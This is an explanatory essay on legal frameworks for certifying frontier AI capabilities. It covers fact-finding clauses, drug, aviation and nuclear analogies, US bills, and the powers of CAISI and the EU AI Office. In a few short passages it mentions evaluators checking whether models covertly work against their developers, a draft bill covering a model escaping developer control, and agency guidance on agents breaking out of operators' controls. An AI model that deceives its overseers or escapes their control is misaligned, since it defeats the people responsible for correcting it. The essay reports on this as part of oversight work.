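# Legal powers to certify the capabilities of frontier AI systems

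## What it means to certify what an AI system can do

Certification is a formal statement by an authorised body that a product has a stated property or meets a stated standard. Aviation authorities, for example, certify aircraft designs, and by law an airline may not put an aircraft into ordinary service without a certificate. Since 2023, researchers, legislators and some AI companies have proposed similar arrangements for the most capable AI models. In the United States, government vetting of these models is voluntary, according to *Check Before Launch*, a paper from the think tank Third Way. By early December 2026, however, members of Congress had published several bills that would make it compulsory.

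The most capable general-purpose AI models of their time are usually called frontier models. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) applied the term to highly capable models that could have dangerous capabilities, but conceded that their definition was too imprecise for a regulator to use. Legislators have mostly relied on an easier measure, training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* compares several such definitions. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 set a provisional threshold of 10^26 operations, and the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" above 10^25. Some drafts add financial thresholds. According to a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), Anthropic's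 policy framework of June 2026 would cover a developer of very large models only if it earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research.

A threshold of this kind determines which models officials should examine. Finding out what a model can do requires a capability evaluation, which tests whether the model can complete a task such as a simulated cyberattack. *Legal Considerations* explains that a developer can estimate compute before training starts, but generally no one can measure capabilities until training ends. Certifiers of capabilities therefore have to assess a trained model, and most proposals have them do this just before release.

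### From a test to a legal consequence

In a hypothetical case, a company called Northlake has trained a model called Heron. A hypothetical statute forbids the release of any frontier model that can take over a defended computer network without human help, until a public agency has approved the model's safeguards.

The agency's evaluators first build a simulated company network of forty machines with ordinary defences to test Heron. They give it a command line and ten hours, and repeat the exercise twenty times. In seven attempts, Heron gains control of the server that manages every user account. The resulting score and logs describe Heron's performance with these tools on this network.

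An agency official then makes a finding, which is an official conclusion of fact based on evidence. She reads the logs and excludes one of the seven successes because an evaluator had mistakenly left a password in a file. She compares the other six with Northlake's own test results. She concludes that Heron can take over a mid-sized company's network without human help. This conclusion goes further than the score because it applies results from a simulated network to real ones.

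The agency then makes a determination, which is an official act that applies a legal standard to findings and so has legal effect. Northlake objects that the simulated network was not "defended" in the statute's sense, because no security staff were watching it. It also argues that a model that fails fourteen times in twenty is not "capable". Further testing will not settle either objection, because both concern what the words of the statute mean. The agency rejects both and determines that Heron falls under the prohibition.

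In this example, the statute sets the legal consequence and gives the agency no choice about it. Northlake may not release Heron until the agency approves its safeguards, and it pays a penalty for every day that it releases Heron without that approval. Other statutes could let officials choose among several consequences.

If Northlake sues, a court will conduct a judicial review, examining whether the official act was lawful and adequately supported. The expertise needed will depend on what Northlake challenges, since a complaint about the stray password requires engineers and one about the word "defended" requires lawyers.

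Legislators can shorten the chain or divide it among several bodies, and the EU's AI Act does some of both. The European Commission may decide that a model has capabilities or an impact equivalent to high-impact capabilities, taking into account criteria that include benchmark results and the number of users. This determination is much like the one about Heron, and it places the model in the class of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". Models trained with more than 10^25 operations are presumed to belong to the same class, without any test of what they can do.

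### What a certificate could state

The agency in the example found that a model has a dangerous capability. An official body could also certify that a model lacks one, or that its safeguards are adequate. People often use the word "safe" without distinguishing these claims, but each needs different evidence.

In principle, one genuine success is enough to show that Heron has the capability. The evaluators have to rule out accidents like the stray password and argue that the simulation resembles real networks, but they do not have to explore everything else that Heron might do.

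It is harder to show that a system lacks a capability than that it has one. Suppose Heron had failed all twenty attempts. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of twenty straight failures is (1 − p)^20. For p = 1/8 this is about 7 percent, so twenty failures would not be very surprising from a model that succeeds one time in eight. An attacker who ran that model ten times would have roughly a 74 percent chance of at least one success. To rule out a success rate above 1 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence, the evaluators would need about 300 failures in a row.

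These calculations apply to only one set-up. Someone else may write better instructions for Heron, connect it to better tools or train it further on hacking problems. Anderljung and colleagues list unexpected and hard-to-detect capabilities among their main reasons for regulating frontier models, and they recommend that developers repeat risk assessments when significant new information about a model's capabilities emerges after release. A certificate of absence is probably still reasonable for a model that falls far short of the task, such as one that cannot write a working script. It is weakest for a model that nearly succeeds, which is the case where a regulator would most want it. The section "Whether capability tests can support a legal finding" covers how far real tests can support such certificates.

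Certifying that safeguards are adequate raises the same difficulty and a second one. Safeguards are the measures that keep people from using a capability for harm, such as training the model to refuse certain requests, filtering its output and restricting who may use it. If the agency's testers spend two weeks trying to get past Heron's safeguards and fail, they have again shown only that particular attempts did not work, and after release many more people will try, for much longer. The second difficulty is deciding what counts as adequate. An official who knew exactly how often attackers would succeed would still have to decide how much harm is acceptable in return for the model's benefits. Measurement can't settle that, so the legislature either sets the level or leaves the choice to the certifier. *Legal Considerations*, written soon after California's governor vetoed a frontier AI bill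 in 2024, describes compute as a proxy for capability and capability as a proxy for risk, and calls risk the hardest of the three to measure.

The difference shows up even in which copy of a model evaluators receive. Developers frequently give the US government's evaluators versions with safeguards reduced or removed, according to the National Institute of Standards and Technology's May 2026 announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI*. These versions are the right ones for finding out what a model can do, but testing them cannot show how well the safeguards on the public version work.

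Some proposals would have verifiers assess something even further from what a test can measure. Under the FRONTIER Act, a July 2026 House bill, private verifiers would assess whether a developer has a framework that, "when followed properly, is adequate for reducing catastrophic risk", according to King in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*. The verifiers would judge the company's plan for managing risk, with test results as one of several inputs.

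The choice of statement also determines whether Heron can be released when the evidence is inconclusive. If a statute forbids release only after a finding of dangerous capability, an undecided agency must allow the release, but if the statute first requires a certificate of adequate safeguards, Heron stays off the market until the agency decides to issue one.

### Certification, approval, accreditation and audit

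A developer can seek a certificate voluntarily to reassure customers, even if it doesn't need one to enter the market. Anderljung and colleagues discuss voluntary certification as a form of self-regulation, but doubt it would be enough without either a supervisory authority that punishes violations or a licence requirement.

Approval before release means that a product may not be released until a public body has certified or licensed it. According to Hashim, Irwin and Ford's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create such a rule for advanced models. Evaluation can also be compulsory without approval being required. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) analyses a framework in which every developer must submit to a government evaluation before release, but the evaluator cannot block the release, whatever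 it finds.

Much then depends on the deadline rule, which determines what happens to a release if the certifier does not decide in time. The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced in November 2026, would give the National Security Agency 30 days to review a model, extendable by another 30. If the government has not finished by then, the developer could deploy the model, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Under the opposite rule, the developer would have to wait until the review was finished.

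Accreditation is official recognition that a laboratory or auditor is competent to test or certify others. In the main American version, the government would license private bodies, called independent verification organizations (IVOs), to assess AI developers or their models. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) describes an arrangement in which a Commerce Department official licenses and oversees them. The word "licence" causes some confusion in this debate because the model needs the licence under MONITOR, whereas the verifier needs it under FRONTIER.

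An audit examines whether a company does what a law, a standard or its own policy requires. The auditor reads records, interviews staff and checks controls, and may never run the model. At a White House meeting on 3 December 2026, companies that had signed a voluntary accord with the Trump administration agreed to hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). One body can do several of these jobs. Under another draft, the Great American AI Act of June 2026, verifiers would perform "audits and assessments" and check that developers comply with the law, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

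### Who evaluates frontier models now

In the United States, the main government evaluator is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department and known until 2025 as the AI Safety Institute. It tests models for capabilities in cyber operations, chemistry and biology, and developers take part voluntarily, according to NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them of unreleased models. Its official name has since changed to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to CNA's October 2026 report *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. The new name matches a September presidential order that required federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO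 Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*. Much of the writing about the bills still uses the older abbreviation.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a government evaluator with no statutory powers of its own, so it depends on developers for access. In September 2026, Kelly relayed reports that UK AISI would not receive new models from OpenAI and Anthropic for testing (*OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute*, 2026). The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act, has a firmer legal basis. The section "What government evaluators may lawfully do today" sets out the powers of all three.

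Private groups work under contract or by invitation. IT Pro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes agreements that OpenAI announced with four such groups in November 2026. METR, a research organisation best known for measuring how long a task AI models can complete, will assess alignment (whether a model behaves as its developer intends) and monitoring in OpenAI's largest training run of its kind. Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether existing safeguards would catch them. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training. Most of this work concerns whether a developer's controls hold, which differs from a finding like the one about Heron. None of the agreements gives an evaluator's conclusion the force of law.

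### The question in three parts

The first dispute over certification is whether the law should require an official finding about what a frontier model can do. Developers already test their own models and invite outsiders to test them, so it is fair to ask what a legal duty would add.

Certification requires a body to make the finding. Third Way names CAISI and IVOs as candidates, while the Gottheimer–Lawler bill would give the role to the National Security Agency. A different body can run the tests. Hashim and colleagues report that MONITOR would leave testing to private verifiers but still require approval before release. American law also restricts the choice through nondelegation, the constitutional limit on handing legislative power to agencies or private bodies.

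The remaining part is what should follow from the finding. This might be only a published report, or it might be a duty to add safeguards, a delay, or a prohibition on release. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to block a model that a verifier had concluded was too dangerous, according to *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece in favour of the bill.

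Current proposals combine these choices in four main ways. The first, used in MONITOR and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, is a public approver. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the Commerce Secretary block a release. The second, used in the FRONTIER Act, is a system of licensed private evaluators. The third gives government only a narrow power to halt a model. Under the draft bill Anthropic has shared with members of Congress, the Commerce Department could act only by asking a federal judge, and only over a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. The fourth, used in President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, is to impose no mandate.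 The order provides for voluntary government access to a model for up to 30 days before the developer shares it with other trusted partners, and it expressly disclaims any authority for compulsory licensing or preclearance.

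## How statutes turn a technical finding into a legal consequence

Congress has made laws depend on officials' findings of fact since the early nineteenth century. The hypothetical Heron statute used a common form, approval before release. American law has at least three others: a finding can bind another official, require an agency to write rules, or have no regulatory effect.

### The parts of a fact-finding clause

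Anyone drafting such a clause has to decide who makes the finding, what they must find, on what evidence, by when, and what legal consequence follows. The law on new drugs, in title 21 of the U.S. Code, covers all of this. It starts by banning anyone from introducing a new drug into interstate commerce unless an approval is in effect.

The Secretary of Health and Human Services formally makes the finding, but in practice the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does the work. The Secretary checks seven grounds for refusing a drug application, including poor manufacturing controls, misleading labels, and test results that "do not show that such drug is safe" for the use on the label. Another ground is that the Secretary has too little information to determine whether the drug is safe, so missing information counts against the applicant. A similar rule for AI would place a heavy burden on developers,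 because it is hard to show that a model lacks a capability.

The Secretary must also refuse a drug if there is no "substantial evidence" that it works. Congress defined that phrase in 1962, in the Statutes at Large's *Public Law 87-781*, as "adequate and well-controlled investigations", including clinical ones, by qualified experts. An FDA regulation, *Adequate and well-controlled studies*, gives the purpose of such studies: to distinguish the drug's effect from placebo effects, biased observation and spontaneous changes in the disease. A stack of letters from satisfied doctors won't do. Congress has since allowed the Secretary to accept one good trial with confirmatory evidence. (Confusingly, the same statute uses "substantial evidence" again for the looser test that courts apply when they review the Secretary's findings.)

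The Secretary has 180 days to approve the application or offer the company a hearing. If he misses the deadline, the drug stays off the market, because the ban continues until an approval takes effect. But the same statute lets a company start a clinical trial 30 days after submitting its safety information, unless the Secretary imposes a "clinical hold", for instance because the drug poses an unreasonable risk to the participants. The rule for trials is more lenient, presumably because a trial exposes fewer people under closer supervision. An AI statute could similarly let a developer begin a limited release to selected customers by default, while general release waited for a decision.

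The statute leaves the Secretary little choice about the consequence. He "shall" approve the drug if he finds none of the grounds for refusal, and otherwise he "shall" refuse it. He cannot refuse a drug for being expensive. But deciding whether a drug is "safe" still involves some policy judgment, since few useful drugs are harmless, and the statute requires him to use a structured assessment of benefits and risks.

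### Why a law may wait for a fact

The US Constitution gives legislative power to Congress. A statute that takes effect only when an official makes a particular finding is therefore open to the objection that the official, rather than Congress, has made the law.

The Supreme Court first rejected that objection in *The Brig Aurora* (1813). Britain and France had been attacking neutral shipping, and Congress had banned trade with both. After the ban lapsed, an act of 1810 provided that if the president proclaimed that one country had stopped its attacks, and the other did not follow within three months, the ban would revive against the other. James Madison proclaimed that France had stopped, and officials in New Orleans seized the *Aurora*'s cargo, which had come from Britain. The cargo's owner argued that Congress had given a proclamation the force of law. The Court saw no reason why Congress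 could not revive its own act "either expressly or conditionally".

Lawyers use the term contingent legislation for a statute that fixes a rule in advance and leaves someone else to say whether the triggering event has happened. This arrangement does not itself make the finding accurate. Madison was probably wrong to find that France had lifted its decrees, because France had promised to do so but went on seizing American ships. The ban revived against Britain anyway. The 1810 act had no equivalent of the drug law's rules on evidence.

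*Field v. Clark* (1892) concerned a less clear-cut kind of fact. The Tariff Act of 1890 exempted sugar, coffee, tea and hides from import duties. The president had to suspend the exemption for any country whose duties on American goods he considered "reciprocally unequal and unreasonable". The Act already listed the duties that would then apply, and the Court upheld it, calling the president a "mere agent" of Congress who ascertained an event. Two justices disagreed with that part of the reasoning, and I think they described the president's role better, because whether a tariff is unreasonable is a different sort of question from whether a navy is still seizing ships.

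In *J.W. Hampton v. United States* (1928), the official had a larger role than in earlier cases. The Tariff Act of 1922 let the president change a duty by up to half to equalise the costs of production at home and abroad. Calvin Coolidge used the power to raise the duty on barium dioxide from four cents a pound to six, a rate that appeared nowhere in the statute. The Court upheld the Act unanimously because Congress had supplied an "intelligible principle" for calculating the duty, and this is still the basic test for delegations to officials.

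An AI statute could fall anywhere along this line. Whether a model can take control of a specified kind of network is fairly close to Madison's question. Whether its safeguards are "adequate" is closer to the question about unreasonable tariffs, unless the legislature defines adequacy. Either could pass the 1928 test, but the developer's lawyers would have more grounds to challenge the second.

### Approval before use

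U.S. aircraft law provides for three certificates, each requiring its own finding. Under title 49 of the U.S. Code, the head of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) "shall issue" a type certificate on finding that a design is "properly designed and manufactured, performs properly, and meets the regulations and minimum standards". A production certificate requires a finding that copies will conform to the approved design. Each aircraft also needs an airworthiness certificate, which requires a finding that it conforms to its type and is in condition for safe operation. The FAA can run tests itself or make the applicant run them.

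Copies of an AI model are identical, so the production stage would add little. The rules for changes are more useful. A manufacturer that alters a certified design can get a supplemental certificate covering only the alteration, and a regulator could issue a similar certificate for a model that its developer has trained further or connected to new tools.

The FAA cannot withhold a certificate on the grounds that the country has enough airliners. It also applies existing standards. The National Academies' *Type Certification and Rule Making* distinguishes checking a design against the rules from writing the rules, which another part of the agency does. When the rules did not anticipate a feature of a design, the FAA writes "special conditions" for it. An AI certifier would probably have to write special conditions for most of its early applicants, because it would have few settled standards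 to apply.

The aircraft statute sets no overall deadline. The FAA and the applicant agree on dates for major milestones. If one is missed, the matter goes automatically to senior managers on both sides, and the aircraft stays uncertified in the meantime.

Under nuclear law, a company may spend billions of dollars building a reactor before it learns whether it may operate it. In 1992 Congress let the Nuclear Regulatory Commission settle most licensing questions before construction, through a combined licence to build and operate. Under title 42 of the U.S. Code, the Commission must list in that licence the inspections, tests and analyses that the company will perform. It must also list the acceptance criteria that are "necessary and sufficient" to give reasonable assurance that the plant complies with the licence and the law. Before the reactor operates, the Commission "shall find that the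 prescribed acceptance criteria are met".

When it makes this last finding, the Commission does not ask whether its criteria were strict enough. Objectors face a similar limit. Under *42 USC 2239*, a request for a hearing must show, on its face, that the plant has missed or will miss a criterion, and what the operational consequences would be. The Commission must publish notice at least 180 days before the company first loads fuel, and anyone affected has 60 days to request a hearing. At Vogtle Unit 3 in Georgia, the Commission issued the combined licence in 2012 and made the final finding in August 2022, after the builders had worked through about 400 items.

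In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) propose three existing regimes as models for AI, taking the certification scheme from aviation, the stages of development from drugs and the emphasis on accident prevention from nuclear reactors. They think American courts would accept approval rules for AI if Congress passed a new statute, but warn that administrative procedure may be too slow to keep up with the technology.

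Fixing the criteria early seems to me at least as useful a feature of nuclear regulation as its accident-prevention measures. A developer could learn what criteria a model would have to meet before starting an expensive training run. But an agency that wrote the criteria before training might later find that the model had a dangerous capability they didn't cover. It would then need a separate power to stop the release, and each use of that power would make the process less predictable for developers.

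The Secretary must also withdraw a drug's approval, after notice and the opportunity for a hearing, if new evidence shows that the drug is unsafe. If the Secretary finds an "imminent hazard" to public health, he can suspend approval at once and hold the hearing afterwards, but he may not delegate that decision. An AI agency could apply the same rule to models that run on a developer's own servers. The rule would achieve much less once a developer had published a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), because anyone could already have a copy.

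### A finding that binds another decision-maker

Federal law sorts drugs with a potential for abuse into five schedules, with the strictest controls in Schedule I. The Attorney General decides where a drug goes, usually through the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). Under title 21 of the U.S. Code, the Attorney General must request "a scientific and medical evaluation" and recommendations from the health secretary before starting proceedings to control a drug or remove it from control. Those recommendations are "binding" on the Attorney General on questions of science and medicine. If the health secretary recommends against controlling a drug, the Attorney General may not control it.

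Congress chose the word "binding" deliberately. In 1970 the Senate passed a version that required the Attorney General only to obtain "advice". Health officials, scientists and doctors objected that the Justice Department lacked the expertise for these decisions, and the House changed the text. The Department of Justice recounts this history in *Questions Related to the Potential Rescheduling of Marijuana* (2024), an opinion on how far and for how long the health department's findings are binding.

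The question arose because the health department recommended in 2023 that marijuana move from Schedule I to Schedule III. A drug can leave Schedule I only if it has a "currently accepted medical use". DEA applied a five-part test that required adequate safety studies and proof from well-controlled studies that the drug works. The health department used a looser test, based on widespread medical experience under state programmes and some credible scientific support.

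The opinion concluded that the health department's overall view on accepted medical use did not bind DEA. Deciding whether a use is "accepted" might require counting how many states allow it or judging how much medical support is enough, which the opinion compared to applying a legal standard to facts. But the department's underlying scientific findings, such as whether credible evidence supports a particular treatment, did bind DEA. The Heron example divided in the same way, since engineers could resolve the question about the stray password but not the meaning of "defended".

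The two departments disagreed about how long the scientific findings bind. The health department argued that they bind throughout, and the statute contains no time limit. DEA replied that they bind only at the start, because it must later hold a formal hearing where anyone may submit contrary evidence, and must decide on the whole record. The Justice Department called this a close question and mostly sided with DEA. In its view, the findings bind until DEA publishes a proposed rule, after which DEA must still give them "significant deference" and may not reassess the science from scratch.

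This binding effect is modest because it lapses before the final decision. In practice, DEA has deferred to the health department more than the doctrine suggests. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in September 2026 that DEA had followed the health department in all 84 applicable cases where DEA had published a final rule, according to Mondaq's *"Marijuana" Rescheduling Delayed, Again* (2026). The count leaves out any recommendation that never reached a final rule, so it is weaker evidence than it looks. GAO also found that the FDA, which does the scientific work, had no written policy on how its staff should evaluate drugs and develop their recommendations. An AI evaluator whose findings bound another official would need a written policy of this kind.

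The Attorney General can also bypass the binding finding. In April 2026 the Justice Department moved state-licensed medical marijuana to Schedule III under a separate power to carry out drug treaties. The Attorney General can use that power "without regard to the findings required" in the ordinary procedure, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Justice Eases Control of Medical Marijuana* (2026). The acting Attorney General said he had chosen the option closest to the health department's findings, but the law did not require him to. Opponents challenged the medical marijuana rules in the federal appeals court in Washington, according to Mondaq's *The Quietest Fight Of DEA's Life* (2026).

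The ordinary procedure has continued for marijuana in general. DEA's administrative judge held hearings in June and July 2026, then paused the case in September to consider the GAO report, according to the National Law Review's *Marijuana Rescheduling Temporarily Paused* (2026). By early November the parties had filed their last briefs, but the judge had not yet made his recommendation, according to *DEA Marijuana Rescheduling Hearing Closes* (2026) by MMJ International Holdings, a company opposed to the change. That was more than three years after the health department made its finding.

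### A finding that triggers a duty to regulate

Section 202 of the Clean Air Act requires the head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set emission standards for new vehicles once he or she judges that the vehicles' emissions contribute to air pollution which "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger public health or welfare". This finding obliges the agency to write rules, and it affects manufacturers only through those rules. Car makers need an EPA certificate to sell new vehicles, but a pollutant does not delay sales if the EPA has not yet made a finding or set a standard for it.

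In 1999 a group of environmental organisations petitioned EPA to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. EPA refused in 2003, arguing that the Clean Air Act did not cover greenhouse gases and that, even if it did, regulation would be unwise at that time, partly because it might interfere with the president's other climate policies and with international negotiations.

The Supreme Court rejected both arguments by five votes to four in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007). It held that greenhouse gases are air pollutants under the Act. EPA could decline to regulate them if it found that they do not contribute to climate change, or if it gave a reasonable explanation, grounded in the statute, of why it could not or would not decide. The Court did not accept a list of policy reasons as such an explanation. The main restriction in this kind of clause is that the agency, which decides whether the danger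 exists, may not refuse to decide because it dislikes the action a finding would require.

The judgment did not set a deadline. In December 2007 EPA e-mailed a draft finding to the White House, but officials there did not open it, according to the EPA official who sent it. EPA did not make the finding until December 2009, under the next administration and ten years after the petition. It found that six greenhouse gases together endanger public health and welfare, and that new vehicles contribute to the problem.

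EPA's 2009 finding did not itself impose requirements on car makers, but the agency followed it with vehicle standards in 2010. A federal appeals court upheld the finding in 2012, and the Supreme Court declined to review that part of the case. EPA later relied on the finding, or made similar ones, when it regulated aircraft and power plants. The first Trump administration weakened several of these rules but left the finding in place.

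In January 2025 President Trump ordered a review of EPA's 2009 finding on greenhouse gases, and that July EPA proposed to rescind it on both legal and scientific grounds. The National Academies responded in September with a report concluding that the finding was accurate and that the evidence for it had grown stronger since 2009. When EPA completed the rescission in February 2026, it relied on legal grounds, arguing that section 202 covers pollution that harms people through local or regional exposure and that Congress had never clearly given the agency power over global climate change. EPA also repealed the greenhouse gas standards for vehicles, because without the finding it had no duty to set them and, on its reading of the law, no power to do so.

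Health and environmental groups challenged the rescission in the federal appeals court in Washington within days, and a coalition of states followed. The challengers argue that *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007) already settled what the Act covers. EPA says the decision settled only whether greenhouse gases are "air pollutants", and left open whether the finding can rest on worldwide effects. The outcome may therefore depend very little on climate science.

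In a similar clause about AI, a duty that begins with a finding would be weak unless the agency also had a deadline for making the finding or refusing to. If a whole body of rules depended on that finding, opponents could undermine them all by getting it removed. Congress could make removal harder by requiring new evidence about the danger itself, but an agency could still argue, as EPA has, that it never had the power.

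### A finding without regulatory force

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States and serious accidents in other kinds of transport. A statute requires it to establish "the facts, circumstances, and cause or probable cause" of each accident. It cannot ground an aircraft, fine an airline, change a safety rule or decide who owes compensation. "[N]o part of a report of the Board" on an accident can be used as evidence in a suit for damages. Courts do admit the investigators' separate factual reports, which omit the Board's conclusions about the cause.

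The bar on evidence exists because NTSB investigators depend on engineers from the manufacturer and the airline, who know the equipment best and would be far more guarded if a jury could see the Board's conclusions. It burdens the victims' relatives, who have to prove the cause again with their own experts.

A finding like this can still have influence. When the Board makes a recommendation to the Secretary of Transportation, the Secretary must reply in writing within 90 days and give reasons for any refusal. But the influence can be slow. A fuel tank explosion destroyed TWA Flight 800 in 1996 and killed 230 people. Within months, the Board recommended that airliners reduce the flammable vapour in their tanks. In 2008, the FAA issued a rule requiring this for many airliners.

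The Institute for Security and Technology analysed a similar framework, with compulsory evaluation and no power to block a release. But the NTSB normally begins work after a crash, when nobody disputes that something went wrong. An AI evaluator would report a danger that might not have hurt anyone yet, so it would probably find it harder to get people to act.

### One capability, four clauses

The four forms are easiest to compare when they concern the same fact. The clauses below are illustrations and do not come from any bill. They share a definition, which also settles both of Northlake's objections in the Heron case:

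> "Intrusion capability" means the ability to gain administrator control of a defended business network, without human help, in at least one in ten attempts. A network is defended if it runs current security software, whether or not staff are watching it.

Heron succeeded in six of its nineteen valid attempts, after the evaluators excluded the one with the stray password. A model with a true success rate of 10 percent would succeed six or more times in nineteen attempts less than 1 percent of the time, so the agency could make the finding with some confidence, at least for networks like the one it built.

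Approval before release:

> A developer may not release a covered model until the Agency finds, based on adequate and repeatable tests, that the model lacks intrusion capability or that its safeguards prevent outsiders from using it. The Agency must decide within 90 days of receiving a complete application.

Northlake can't release Heron until it satisfies the Agency about the safeguards. If the Agency misses its deadline, Northlake can ask a court to order a decision, but it still can't release the model. The Agency isn't allowed to approve Heron on the ground that hospitals would find it useful. A real statute would need to replace the word "prevent" with a tolerable failure rate, or tell the Agency to set one.

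A finding that binds another official:

> Before restricting the release of a covered model because of intrusion capability, the Secretary of Commerce shall obtain a finding from the Institute on whether the model has it. The Institute shall first consider the developer's evidence. Its finding binds the Secretary until the end of any proceeding.

Here Northlake can release Heron unless the Secretary steps in. The Secretary must accept that Heron has the capability, but can still conclude that its safeguards are good enough or that network defenders need the model. The last two sentences respond to the marijuana dispute by keeping the finding in force through the final decision and letting the developer contest the science before the finding becomes fixed.

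A finding that triggers rules:

> By 1 July each year the Agency shall determine whether any covered model has intrusion capability. Within six months of finding that one does, it shall issue safeguard rules for all models that have the capability.

Northlake's competitors would face the same rules as Northlake, which is an advantage over deciding model by model. The disadvantage is that if Northlake released Heron at the start of August, it could sell the model for seventeen months before any rules were in place. The Agency may choose the safeguards, but it may not decide that the industry would be better off without any.

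A finding with no regulatory force:

> The Board shall test each covered model for intrusion capability and publish its findings within 60 days of release. The findings impose no duty on any person, and no court may admit them as evidence in an action for damages.

Northlake keeps selling Heron while customers, insurers and members of Congress read the report. Criminals read it too, and learn which model is good at breaking into networks. The Board would need to withhold details, and perhaps warn the developer and the government some time before publishing. Someone whose network Heron had wrecked could not use the Board's findings in a suit for damages against Northlake.

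| Clause | Heron has the capability | The tests are inconclusive | Left to someone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | No release until the Agency accepts the safeguards | No release on the strength of the tests; safeguards might still qualify | Whether the model's benefits justify the risk |
| Binding finding | The Secretary may restrict release | Release continues | The Secretary decides what to do about the capability |
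| Trigger for rules | Release continues until the rules take effect | Release continues, and the Agency looks again next year | Congress has already decided that rules must follow |
| Report only | Release continues | Release continues, and the Board reports the uncertainty | Everything except the facts |

The clauses also differ in how much damage a wrong finding can do. Suppose the evaluators test Heron badly and wrongly find that it lacks the capability. Under the report clause, readers are falsely reassured, but anyone can publish better tests. Under the trigger clause, the mistake may last until the following July. Under the approval clause, Northlake releases a dangerous model with an official finding that it lacks the capability. The binding clause would give the Secretary no power to restrict Heron, even if intelligence showed that criminals were already using it to take over networks.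 The approval and binding clauses therefore need a provision for new evidence, like the one in drug law, that lets the evaluator reopen its finding and lets an official act before the hearing if the hazard is imminent.

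## What government evaluators may lawfully do today

No federal statute in the United States attaches legal consequences to a frontier model's capabilities. American evaluators test these models with developers' permission, and when officials wanted to restrict two models already on the market in June 2026, they had to use export law. A European Union statute written for the purpose has, since 2 August 2026, allowed officials to demand access to a model, test it and press its developer to withdraw it, with fines for refusal.

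### Testing by agreement in the United States

The Commerce Department set up CAISI in November 2023, shortly after President Biden signed Executive Order 14110. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which has general authority from Congress to study AI and support voluntary standards for it. No statute mentions CAISI, so the executive branch can reshape it at will. According to NIST, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick directed CAISI to serve as the industry's main government contact for testing. In October 2026, CNA relayed a report that the White House planned to take over three of CAISI's senior officials, who would answer to two presidential advisers.

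CAISI gets unreleased models through agreements with their developers. It announced the first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. The May 2026 agreements added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. They provide for evaluation before and after release, joint research and testing in classified settings. Evaluators from other agencies may take part. NIST lists the agreements' aims as sharing information, "driving voluntary product improvements" and keeping the government informed about what AI can do.

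Under such an agreement, CAISI could have run the exercise in which Northlake's model, Heron, took over a simulated network. It could have warned Northlake and other agencies about the result and suggested better safeguards, but it could not have ordered Northlake to adopt them or delay the release. CAISI needs no agreement to test a model that anyone can download, and in 2025 it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. But a warning about a model that is already available comes too late to affect its release.

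CAISI can also publish advice. In October 2026, it joined the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) in listing ten practices for handling AI agents that break out of their operators' controls during training or testing. All ten are voluntary (National Law Review, *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, 2026).

### What the codifying bills would change

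Two bills would give the evaluator a statutory basis. The AI Security and Innovation Act, H.R. 9363, would establish a Center for AI Security and Innovation within NIST. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) would give the center's director 180 days to define which AI systems the center covers, based on their characteristics and capabilities. The director could then sign voluntary agreements to evaluate them. The center would have no regulatory, rule-making or enforcement authority, and the provision creating it would expire after five years.

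The bill would also bar federal, state, local and tribal governments from regulating a developer's related activities using information that the developer gave the center. Suppose Northlake gives the center Heron and its own test results, and the center finds that Heron can take over a network. A state attorney general could not use Northlake's results to regulate the model. It is less clear whether she could use the center's results, because the center produced them itself, but by testing a model that Northlake supplied.

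This restriction encourages companies to share what they know, as does the rule that keeps the NTSB's conclusions out of damages suits. But a legislature that wanted to base an approval rule on the center's findings would probably have to repeal or amend the restriction first.

The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (S. 3952, 2026) came earlier and has a narrower purpose. Under the bill, a center at NIST would help companies and agencies develop "voluntary best practices" for assessing AI systems. The center would use public information or whatever companies chose to provide, and its director would gain no new enforcement authority. Only the company and the center could see the company's confidential material, although the center could share aggregated information with other agencies. Read literally, that restriction could stop NSA staff from examining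 an unreleased model alongside CAISI, which the current agreements allow.

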